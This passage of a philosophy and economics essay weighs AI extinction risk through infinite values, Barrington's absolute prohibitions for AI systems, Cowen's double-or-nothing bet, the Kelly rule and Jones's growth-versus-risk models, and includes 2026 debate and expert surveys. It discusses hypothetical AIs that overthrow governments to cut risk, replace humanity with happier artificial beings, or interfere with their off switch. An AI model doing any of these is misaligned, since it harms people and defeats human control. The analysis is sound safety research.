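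The finite numbers also allow the comparison Leben wanted. Suppose a ten-year pause lowers the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point but raises the risk from other causes by a tenth of a point. The added risk offsets only part of the reduction, leaving a net reduction of 0.9 points, worth about nine million years of the future. The loss from the delay still counts, though it is tiny in comparison.

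The conclusion depends on counting the loss of people who would never exist. Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only for people who actually live. If extinction cut 40 years from each of six billion lives, the loss would be 240 billion years of life. Bostrom puts this enormous disaster in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. If AI would otherwise give each of those people ten more years, someone who counted only these people's years of life could accept up to a 20% risk of extinction. Bostrom adds that some people alive today might survive long enough to share in a vast future, which would raise the stakes for them and give them a reason to want faster progress.

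He sets aside the possibility of affecting infinitely many people, which *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) discusses. According to an influential but disputed theory of the early universe, space contains infinitely many near-duplicates of everything on Earth, so the total value of the universe may already be infinite. This possibility counts against Leben's premise, because taking humanity away from an infinite total leaves an infinite total. Extinction would apparently make no difference, and neither would saving a life.

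Tarsney and Wilkinson avoid this absurd result by comparing two outcomes place by place, or person by person, and adding up the differences.

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Every later location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in outcome A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value in outcome B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One outcome can be better than another by one unit even if both have infinite total value. Such outcomes can be compared by adding up the differences between them, and almost every theory of value in infinite worlds agrees with this method when the differences have a definite sum. It follows that people who can affect only a finite part of the universe may reason as if nothing else existed. The loss from extinction is then finite, however large the universe is.

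Extinction would be an infinite loss if humanity's own future could have infinite value. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider it improbable but not impossible that present actions have infinite predictable effects, and they say that such cases raise unsolved problems. This possibility is the best support for Leben's second premise. It shows only that extinction might be an infinite loss, but through contagion even a small chance of an infinite loss would make the expected loss infinite. The same reasoning applies to extinction that AI would have prevented, so the choice would still depend on whether extinction is more likely with AI or without it.

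### Endless suffering

Extinction may not be the worst possible outcome, because AI might instead keep people or other conscious beings in misery forever. This outcome corresponds to damnation in Pascal's argument, though his readers disagree about whether damnation is infinitely bad, partly because he wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. If extinction and endless misery are both worth minus infinity, they are equally bad, although most people would surely choose extinction.

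Hyperreal values can distinguish the loss from extinction from the loss from endless misery. Suppose an endless happy future is worth ω, extinction 0 and endless misery −ω. Compared with the happy future, extinction loses ω and misery loses 2ω, so one percentage point of risk of endless misery is as bad as two points of risk of extinction. A policy with a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of the happy future is worth 0.85ω, while a policy with a 10% chance of endless misery and a 90% chance of the happy future is worth 0.8ω. The first policy is better, but someone who looked only at the risk of extinction would choose the second.

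On the same scale, if endless misery were more likely than endless happiness, extinction would be better than survival. Leben's second premise therefore rests on the assumption that humanity's future would probably be good. Finite values would still require this assumption, since a very long future of suffering could outweigh a less likely happy one.

### Absolute prohibitions for AI systems

An AI that treated extinction as an infinite loss could itself be dangerous, because it would accept any finite harm, such as the overthrow of every government, to lower the risk of extinction by even one in a trillion. A different approach, which Barrington (2023) argues for in *Absolutist AI*, is to train AI systems with absolute prohibitions on certain actions, whatever good those actions might do. A prohibition on killing, for example, would forbid the system to kill without requiring it to prevent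 deaths by every available means.

The main argument is that designers may fail to give an AI the values they intended. Suppose they think there is one chance in a billion that they would ever want it to kill millions of people, and one chance in 100 that faulty training would lead it to conclude that it should. If the AI does reach that conclusion, faulty training is 10 million times more likely to be the reason than the designers' actual wishes, so a prohibition will almost always prevent a mistake.

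A prohibition could also prevent a catastrophe that maximizes value. Barrington imagines that the resources needed to make 100 humans happy could make a million artificial beings ten times happier than the humans. An AI that maximized total well-being might replace humanity with them. Bostrom's larger estimate of future lives also counts simulated minds, so by that measure the replacement need not be a loss. Designers could train the AI to believe that humans are more valuable than any number of these beings. But if that belief is false, the AI may abandon it after seeing the evidence, or draw strange conclusions from the belief. It might decide that human DNA is what matters and fill the world with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. An AI with a prohibition could believe the replacement would be an improvement and still refuse to carry it out.

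The same approach might help with shutting an AI down. Earlier proposals tried to make the system indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch, which is very difficult. Barrington's system could prefer to stay on, as long as it had duties not to interfere with the switch and to shut down when someone presses it. The duties would need careful wording, because a system forbidden to kill could make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

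Absolute prohibitions on killing have long been hard to apply to risky actions. If they cover only actions that are certain to kill, they allow a 99% chance of killing someone, and if they cover any chance of killing, they forbid driving to the supermarket. Barrington proposes calculating how seriously an action is expected to violate a duty, rounding that figure, and using ordinary expected value to choose between actions with the same rounded figure. Suppose the system rounds to the nearest thousandth of a death. A one-in-10-million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so a useful trip with that risk is allowed. The same chance of killing a billion people amounts to 100 expected deaths, so it is forbidden. Leben's threshold would treat both risks alike, because it depends only on the probability.

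Rounding still produces a sudden jump. A 0.049% chance of killing one person rounds to zero but a 0.051% chance does not, so no benefit could justify taking the 0.051% chance if another option's risk rounds to zero. Barrington accepts this, because a system that always traded risk against benefit would be maximizing expected value. Like Buffon's threshold, rounding could also let many small risks add up to a large one, so Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the system takes on more risk.

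The model violates Savage's principle about unanswered questions, as one of Barrington's examples shows. Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, with exactly one of its 100 chambers loaded. If it is chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero here, Ronnie should pull the trigger to protect the others. Yet if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, he would have to refuse, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to scare Amber. He therefore gets a better result by not finding out. Barrington replies that an agent with absolute duties does not judge actions only by their results, so a worse result does not prove that the agent is irrational.

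Some researchers expect advanced AI to abandon rules that forbid certain risks, because agents that don't maximize expected value miss opportunities. Barrington thinks training can prevent this by penalizing forbidden risks even when they turn out well. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the system should lose reward for prescribing it even when the headache goes away. Another approach uses one component to propose actions and a second to veto those with unacceptable risks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have used a similar design successfully in limited settings, but Barrington's broader case is theoretical.

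Barrington's model is for AI systems, but applying it to their developers would change Leben's comparison. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone could reasonably round down to zero. Developers who decline to build AI do not kill anyone, though they may fail to save humanity from some other danger. Someone with an absolute duty not to kill, and no equally strict duty to save lives, could therefore refuse to build AI without treating extinction as an infinite loss.

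## Risking extinction for unbounded gains from AI

If extinction is infinitely bad, no finite benefit from AI can justify any risk of it. The opposite problem arises if the benefits have no upper limit, because a large enough gain can make up for a very high risk of extinction. A bet that the economist Tyler Cowen described in 2022 shows that the gains don't have to be infinite for this to happen.

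### Betting the world at 51%

On his podcast, Cowen put the bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The bet offers a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would play if the second Earth really doubled the total value. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing, and suggested that the St. Petersburg paradox would then lead him to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

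| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | about 2 in 10^15 | about 10^15 | 2.7 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10^30 | about 10^30 | 7.2 |

At every stage, playing another round has a higher expected value than stopping. If there are now W Earths, stopping keeps W, and another round is worth 0.51 × 2W, or 1.02W. Someone who maximizes expected value and values each additional Earth as much as the first will therefore keep playing until they lose everything, which eventually happens with probability 1.

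In the St. Petersburg game, coin tosses determine when play ends, and the player always leaves with a prize. Cowen's game ends only when the player stops or the world is destroyed. Any plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds has a finite expected value, but adding another round always raises that value by 2%, so no plan is best. This resembles Shapley's Blank Check, except that a player who keeps playing Cowen's game ends up with nothing.

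Suppose chance decides when to stop, with a 1% probability after each round that play ends for good. The probability that play continues falls by 1% per round while the expected number of Earths rises by 2%, so the expected value is infinite, even though the probability that anything survives is only about 1%.

Even slightly diminishing returns are enough to reject Cowen's bet, because it is barely favourable. A player should refuse the first round if a second Earth would add less than about 96% of the value of the first. But slightly diminishing returns would not be enough to reject a bet with better odds, such as a 99.9% chance of ten times as many Earths. That bet is essentially one of the devil's trades that Beckstead and Thomas describe, and only a fairly strict limit on value gives a reason to refuse a long series of them.

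### The Kelly rule

Many gamblers and investors would reject Cowen's bet for a different reason, which comes from a rule that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956. Kelly asked what fraction of their money a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. For even-money bets with a 51% chance of winning, a gambler who always stakes a fraction f has a long-run growth rate per round of

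0.51 × log(1 + f) + 0.49 × log(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest when f is 0.02, so the gambler should stake 2% each time. With typical luck, they will have about 7.4 times their starting money after 10,000 rounds. Cowen's game requires the player to stake everything, so f is 1. The formula then contains the logarithm of zero, so the growth rate is minus infinity and the player should refuse.

Ole Peters, who interprets Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm as a growth rate, distinguishes an average over many copies of a gamble from an average over time. If many separate worlds played Cowen's game, the average number of Earths per world would grow by 2% a round. But almost all of those worlds would soon be gone, and someone living in one can't benefit from the others' gains.

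Paul Samuelson was the best-known critic of the Kelly rule. He accepted that a gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction, if they play for long enough. But he denied that this makes it the right rule for everyone, because a bolder gambler's rare wins may be large enough to outweigh their likely losses. After 100 rounds, a gambler who follows the Kelly rule has on average 1.04 times their original money, while one who stakes everything each round has on average 7.2 times. A person who values every dollar equally has no reason to give up the higher average just because they will probably lose.

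Samuelson's objection is correct but incomplete. The Kelly rule describes what will almost certainly happen over many bets, but a person still has to decide how to value the unlikely outcomes. Like Bernoulli's logarithm, the rule also treats total ruin as an infinite loss, so its advice about a single bet can be just as extreme.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, an essay on the economics of AI risk, equates the Kelly rule with logarithmic utility and calls it very risky. Logarithmic utility can support huge gambles if it is applied to the consumption of survivors and extinction counts as a finite loss, even though a gambler following the Kelly rule would accept no chance of ruin.

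### A one-in-three risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones makes both of these assumptions in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), where he examines how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use the AI, and if people survive, they keep the resulting level of consumption forever.

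Whether another year of AI is worth the risk depends on how much a year of life is worth. Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that Americans typically put on the life of a 40-year-old, who might live 40 more years. A year of life is then worth $250,000, or about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. If v is this ratio, another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and a 1% chance of losing something worth v times consumption. The gain is larger than the expected loss as long as v is less than 10.

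The ratio rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose and an additional dollar matters less to them. With logarithmic utility, v equals 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Society should therefore stop using AI when

6 + log c = 10

This gives log c = 4, so consumption is about 55 times today's level. Reaching it takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% annual risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The best choice in this model is therefore to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.

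If the annual risk is 2% instead, using AI makes sense only while v is below 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to say which is closer. With logarithmic utility, people therefore can't use the model to decide whether to accept a one-in-three risk or no risk at all.

The result also depends on how quickly additional consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to half its previous value if risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. The table also includes results for an annual risk of 0.5%, using the same formula.

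| Risk aversion | Annual risk of 0.5% | Annual risk of 1% | Annual risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% risk for 1.2 million times the consumption | 33% risk for 55 times | don't use AI |
| 2 | 5% risk for 3 times | 4% risk for 1.57 times | don't use AI |
| 3 | 3% risk for 1.8 times | 2% risk for 1.27 times | don't use AI |

In the first row, halving AI's annual extinction risk raises the total risk that society should accept from 33% to 50%, because people would use AI for 140 years instead of 40. In this case, safety improvements would make extinction more likely. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the total risk hardly changes.

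Logarithmic utility justifies such large gambles here because Jones gives death a utility of zero and an average American's current life a utility of 6. Consumption would have to fall to about 1/400 of its present level, or $100 a year, for life to be no better than death. Extinction is therefore a loss of 6 units for an average American today, whereas ruin is an infinite loss in Kelly's formula. The utility gained from higher consumption, meanwhile, has no upper limit.

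Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. If the annual risk is 1%, then under the formula someone with half the average American's consumption and a risk aversion of 2 should use AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction, while the average American should accept only 4%. The acceptable level of risk therefore varies between people, even if they all agree about the dangers.

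### Infinite consumption

An economic singularity seems to offer much more than a 55-fold increase. In Jones's other model, AI either kills everyone at once or immediately makes consumption infinite. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The cutoff is the highest risk of extinction at which using AI is still better than continuing without it. If AI doesn't change how long people live, the formula is

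cutoff = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × g / r)

Here γ is risk aversion, v is the value of a year of life (6), g is normal growth (2%) and r is the discount rate. Jones sets r at 2%, including 1% for the annual death rate.

With a risk aversion of 2, the first fraction is 1/(1 + 6), or 1/7, and the second is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. Their product is 1/14, so the cutoff is 7.1%. With a risk aversion of 3, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and the cutoff is 2.6%.

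When risk aversion is 2, a person's utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so it can never exceed 7. The average American, with c = 1, is already at 6, so even infinite consumption would add only one seventh of the maximum. After discounting, ordinary growth without AI would provide half of that gain, which leaves one fourteenth for AI to add.

| Risk aversion | Utility today | Highest possible utility | Cutoff for an immediate singularity |
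|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 6 | no limit | 100% |
| 1.01 | 6 | 106 | 93.4% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 2.6% |

If risk aversion is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption has infinite utility. Any chance of reaching it is then better than every finite alternative, as any chance of salvation was for Pascal. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that economists mostly assume a risk aversion above 1.

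A ceiling on utility doesn't guarantee caution. At a risk aversion of 1.01, people have a utility of 6 out of a possible 106, so they should accept a 93.4% risk of extinction. At 2 or 3, the highest acceptable risk is much lower because people in rich countries are already close to the ceiling. For the same reason, infinite consumption is hardly better than fast growth. If AI raises growth to 10% a year instead of bringing a singularity, the highest acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 falls only from 7.1% to 4.9%.

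*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts measured risk aversion at about 1.5, which gives a cutoff of one in six under the formula. But these measurements come from people's choices about ordinary amounts of money, and nobody has observed how much people value a millionfold increase in consumption. Suppose utility is 7 − 1/c plus one millionth of log c. The extra term is far too small for any survey or experiment to detect, but it removes the ceiling on utility and raises the cutoff from 7.1% to 100%. Menger used the same kind of reasoning against Bernoulli.

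This problem disappears when consumption is very large but finite. Even if consumption rose by a factor of 10^80, the extra term would add only about 0.0002 units of utility, and the cutoff would barely change. A real economy has finite resources and can't provide infinite consumption, so there is little reason to base the decision on the infinite case. Under fully logarithmic utility, finite gains would still justify reckless risks. Compared with staying at today's consumption forever, a millionfold increase would justify up to a 70% risk of extinction, and a 10^80-fold increase would justify up to a 97% risk.

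### Longer lives and larger populations

AI might also help people live longer, and this changes the results much more than faster growth does. Jones considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also lowers the discount rate, so that future people count for more. With a risk aversion of 2, the cutoffs for a singularity are as follows:

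| | Death rate stays at 1% | Death rate falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discounting | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Little discounting | 3.1% | 91.2% |

If AI doesn't reduce mortality, giving more weight to the future makes people more cautious. Ordinary growth has more time to bring them close to the ceiling, so they gain less from the singularity and lose more from extinction. As r approaches zero, the cutoff also falls to zero, so no risk of extinction is worth taking, even for infinite consumption.

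If AI halves mortality, giving more weight to the future has the opposite effect. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how much life there is. The benefit of doubling life also isn't limited in the way that the benefit of doubling consumption is.

The 91% figure also depends heavily on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. With little discounting, r falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. The discounted future is then worth 1/0.0005, or 2,000 years at today's population, instead of about 182. A future worth 11 times as much would justify a 10-in-11 (91%) risk of losing everything, even without counting any gains in consumption.

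The formula depends only on the difference between the birth rate and the death rate, so longer lives raise the cutoff only by making the population grow faster. If people who lived to 200 had fewer children and the population grew no faster, the cutoff would return to 3.1%. An AI that didn't improve health but raised the birth rate by half a percentage point would also justify a 91% risk. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* objects that an AI capable of doubling lifespans would surely change birth rates too, especially if AI systems count as people.

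Jones responds to the worry about population growth with a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, and a utilitarian should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve that. This is still an enormous risk, and the conclusion depends on the view that twice as much life is twice as good.

In the version with a growing population, the cutoff approaches 100% if r approaches zero with AI while remaining positive without it. The total value of the future with AI then grows without limit, although no person's utility can exceed 7. Infinite value can therefore return through the number of lives, even when there is a limit on how good each life can be.

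### Individual preferences and the fate of humanity

The most important objection to these models is that they value lives using people's choices about individual risks, such as how much more pay workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. A worker who accepts such a job risks their own life, but their family, their country and everything else they care about would survive them, so their choice doesn't show what they would accept in return for a risk that everyone dies together.

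Jones acknowledges this limitation of his models, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction would be much worse. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh pointed out that societies can rebuild after wars, fires and financial crises, but not after extinction.

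Adding a penalty for extinction lowers the cutoff considerably. If the end of humanity involves a further loss equal to ten times the value of the future that the model already counts, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 0.7% with a risk aversion of 2. The formula doesn't determine how large the penalty should be, because that depends on how bad it would be for future generations never to exist and for human history to end.

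The gamble also raises a question of consent. People may be entitled to risk their own lives for great wealth, but here they would also be risking the lives of children, people who get none of the wealth and people who would refuse. In the model, one planner chooses for everyone. Averaging individual preferences is a reasonable way to decide how much to spend on road safety, where each person faces a small risk and society will continue whatever happens. It is much less clear that a majority could use such an average to justify gambling with everyone's life.

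On the other hand, citizens' preferences are an obvious basis for a democratic government's policies. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments cannot base policy on the vast value of the distant future, because doing so would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think the case for preventing catastrophes is already strong under standard cost-benefit analysis.

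In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual U.S. output per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If the danger from AI is at least that large, similar spending on safety could be worthwhile. The same method that justifies a one-in-three risk of extinction under logarithmic utility can therefore also justify spending far more on safety, even if only people alive today count.

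### Waiting, and sharing the gains

Jones's models offer a choice between taking the risk now and never taking it, though he notes that people might do better to delay AI until it is safer. An essay for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extends the simpler model to include the option of a pause for safety research and economic growth from sources other than AI. This other growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people give up less by declining it.

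Suppose that in the singularity model the risk of extinction is 5% and risk aversion is 2. The risk is below the cutoff of 7.1%, so using AI now is better than never using it. But waiting ten years would be better still if it reduced the risk to 3%. People would go without infinite consumption for a decade, but they would lose little because their utility is already fairly close to its ceiling. A risk below the cutoff therefore makes the gamble better than giving up AI altogether, but not necessarily better than waiting.

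The models also assume that everyone shares equally in the gains. Suppose a singularity makes a tenth of the population infinitely rich while everyone else continues with 2% growth. With a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 0.8%. Total wealth would still be infinite, but most people would have faced the same risk of dying and be no better off than they would have been without AI.

### The dispute in 2026

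Jones's paper reached a much wider audience in June 2026. The Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru reported that Jones, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, had drawn wide attention after the *Financial Times* wrote about his research. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, posted the sentence in which Jones calls a one-in-three chance of ending human existence optimal "with log utility".

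Some coverage didn't explain how much that condition matters. Ksenia Kovalenko (2026), writing in the Ukrainian magazine *Focus* under a headline about an "acceptable" 33% chance of extinction, quoted the sentence and concluded that Jones considers such a risk acceptable. She didn't mention that the same paper recommends accepting a risk of 4% or less when risk aversion is 2 or 3, or not using AI at all when the annual danger is 2%. Jones had told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that the one-in-three result was "surprising".

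The criticism misrepresented Jones's view, but his model does justify large risks under some assumptions. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, an extinction risk of more than 25% is acceptable in his model if AI halves mortality, and more than 90% if people also discount the future less. These figures don't depend on logarithmic utility, and they deserve more scrutiny than the sentence that spread online.

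Kovalenko also quoted an objection from social media that the gamble is unlike poker, where a player who follows the mathematics will come out ahead in the long run even after losing a hand. Humanity can't play again after losing. This point, which is the main insight behind the Kelly rule, refutes any defence of the gamble based on long-run averages. Jones doesn't need that defence, however. He puts a value on the loss from extinction and compares it with the gains, so a critic has to show that he underestimates the loss or that the two can't legitimately be compared.

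In September, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he also thought the company had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, had estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. These figures are above Jones's cutoffs for a singularity at a risk aversion of 2 or 3, but below the cutoffs if AI also halves mortality. So people who accept both Hubinger's estimate and Jones's model could still disagree about whether to continue developing AI if they disagree about how much it will improve medicine.

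The economist Justin Wolfers argued for more caution. His post of 23 September, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, applied cost-benefit analysis and utility functions to AI safety. Five days later, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers 2026) responded to the worry that slowing down AI might sacrifice American companies' huge investments in it. He wrote that people should get more comfortable with losing this money. The investments amount to only a year or two of economic growth, while he would measure the possible gains and losses from AI in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

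Wolfers's figures are plausible. At $10 million each, the lives of the eight billion people now alive are worth $80 quadrillion, and including future generations could bring the total to quintillions. These values are finite, so the benefits of AI could outweigh the expected loss if the risk were small enough or the benefits large enough. Wolfers counts vast benefits as well as vast costs, including longer lives and much less drudgery. His comparison shows that investors' losses are a poor reason to avoid safety measures, but it doesn't show how much of the growth from AI people should give up for a given reduction in risk.

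Wolfers adds that if markets were left alone, most of the gains would go to whoever owns the scarce resources, possibly a few people or even one. He says that how to share the gains is an ethical question on which economists have no special authority. The same is true of the decision to risk extinction, because economic models can't produce a cutoff without an ethical judgment about whose lives count.

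In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. This gain doesn't come from human consumption, so the ceiling that produces cautious results in Jones's models doesn't limit it. If success would create 1,000 happy AIs for every human, and each counted as much as a human, maximizing total well-being would justify a risk of about 99.9% of losing everything. If the AIs would flourish without people, even certain human extinction could count as an improvement, as in Barrington's example.

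A utilitarian could reply that this is a reason for caution, since an AI that escapes human control might have no feelings or might create vast suffering. Bostrom's estimates also favour safety over speed. This is a good argument against rushing, but it wouldn't protect humanity if people could reliably be replaced with happier AIs. Someone who would still reject the replacement needs either a reason to value human survival for its own sake or an absolute prohibition on killing like Barrington's.

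## Whether concern about AI risk depends on tiny probabilities

Critics of efforts to prevent extinction from AI often compare them to Pascal's wager or Pascal's mugging. They suspect that people who worry about AI have little evidence of danger and rely on a loss so vast that it would justify concern even if it were extremely unlikely. If so, the objections to fanaticism, which favours tiny chances of huge gains over certain but smaller ones, also apply to work on AI risk.

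### The charge and the main reply

The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in *Vox* in 2015 that people at an effective altruism conference he attended at Google had defended work on AI risk by multiplying small reductions in the risk by enormous numbers of future lives. He argued that the same logic would justify paying a wizard $10 for a spell to prevent extinction, as long as there was some chance that the wizard was telling the truth. He added that nobody knew whether a donation to AI safety lowered the risk by a very small amount or by an amount so much smaller that it wouldn't matter even with so many lives at stake.

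Other critics dismiss the danger without mentioning Pascal. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes the complaint in a *Nature* editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". He also quotes critics in a *Washington Post* article who said that claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research".

Price answers with the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He admits that this rule seems to prohibit almost anything if someone claims it could cause a big enough disaster, which he identifies as the problem of Pascal's mugging. But he thinks the problem isn't relevant to AI, "where claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny".

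Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 10 million amounts to 800 expected deaths, so a person could accept his limit without giving extinction an infinite or even an especially large value. A risk that is said to be tiny may also be much larger. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

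The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same reply in a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). In the main text, he concludes that the possibility of a superintelligent AI discovering and obeying objective moral truths lowers the risk of catastrophe, but not to zero. Concern based only on the risk being "not zero" would be Pascalian, and Häggström says he is wary of the phrase because it suggests a very small number. He puts the risk at around 10% over the next 100 years.

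### How large the claimed probabilities are

The best-known evidence comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In 2023, her team asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace and colleagues surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and posted the results in September 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that more than half of them gave a probability of at least 10%.

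The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covers the narrower question of whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In May and June 2026, experts answered it for two scenarios for 2030, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

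| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the lowest of these figures, 0.08%, is eight times Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability. But the survey question doesn't require extinction, and Grace's question also covers outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The probability of extinction alone must be lower than either question's figure.

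Some individual estimates are much higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. By contrast, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, also says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

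Gut feelings about AI risk are still gut feelings when a survey collects them from more people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the way the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. Another worry is that people who fear AI are more likely to take part. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 15% of the people her team contacted took part, and that researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but the matching medians also suggest that the 5% doesn't come from careful study.

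Grace's FAQ also raises the possibility that people who say 5% mean something far smaller, such as 0.01% or even 0.000001%, because they aren't used to thinking in probabilities. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, while a 0.000001% chance is 80. This explanation is less likely for the experts in the newer survey, because someone who answers 0.08% for one scenario and 10% for another is distinguishing between small probabilities.

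In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking for probabilities at all, because such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. In the summer of 2024, they asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while 4% named alignment and control and 3% named existential risk. The team analysed 4,260 responses from almost 100,000 invitations, so the response rate was much lower than in Grace's survey.

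The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which they think are almost certain. But we might expect someone who really believed there was a one-in-20 chance of extinction to mention it. This suggests that many researchers aren't very confident in their estimates. According to Axios, a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty".

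Even so, the main reply to the Pascalian charge doesn't need accurate estimates. If the true risk is only a hundredth of the 10% that Häggström suggests, it is still 1 in 1,000, a level of risk that people take seriously in medicine and engineering. The charge would succeed if the risk were one in a trillion, but very few people who have studied the question claim to know that it is that low. Their estimates could all be too high, but criticizing Pascal's reasoning isn't enough to show that without an argument about AI.

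### One person's share

Matthews's point about donations is harder to answer, because the probability of a catastrophe may be 10% while the probability that a particular person prevents it is tiny.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and thinks more people should consider the question seriously. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

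The arithmetic is 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected lives, where 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall in the risk from 10% to 9.9%. If the mathematicians instead removed one thousandth of a 10% risk, they would save 800,000 expected lives.

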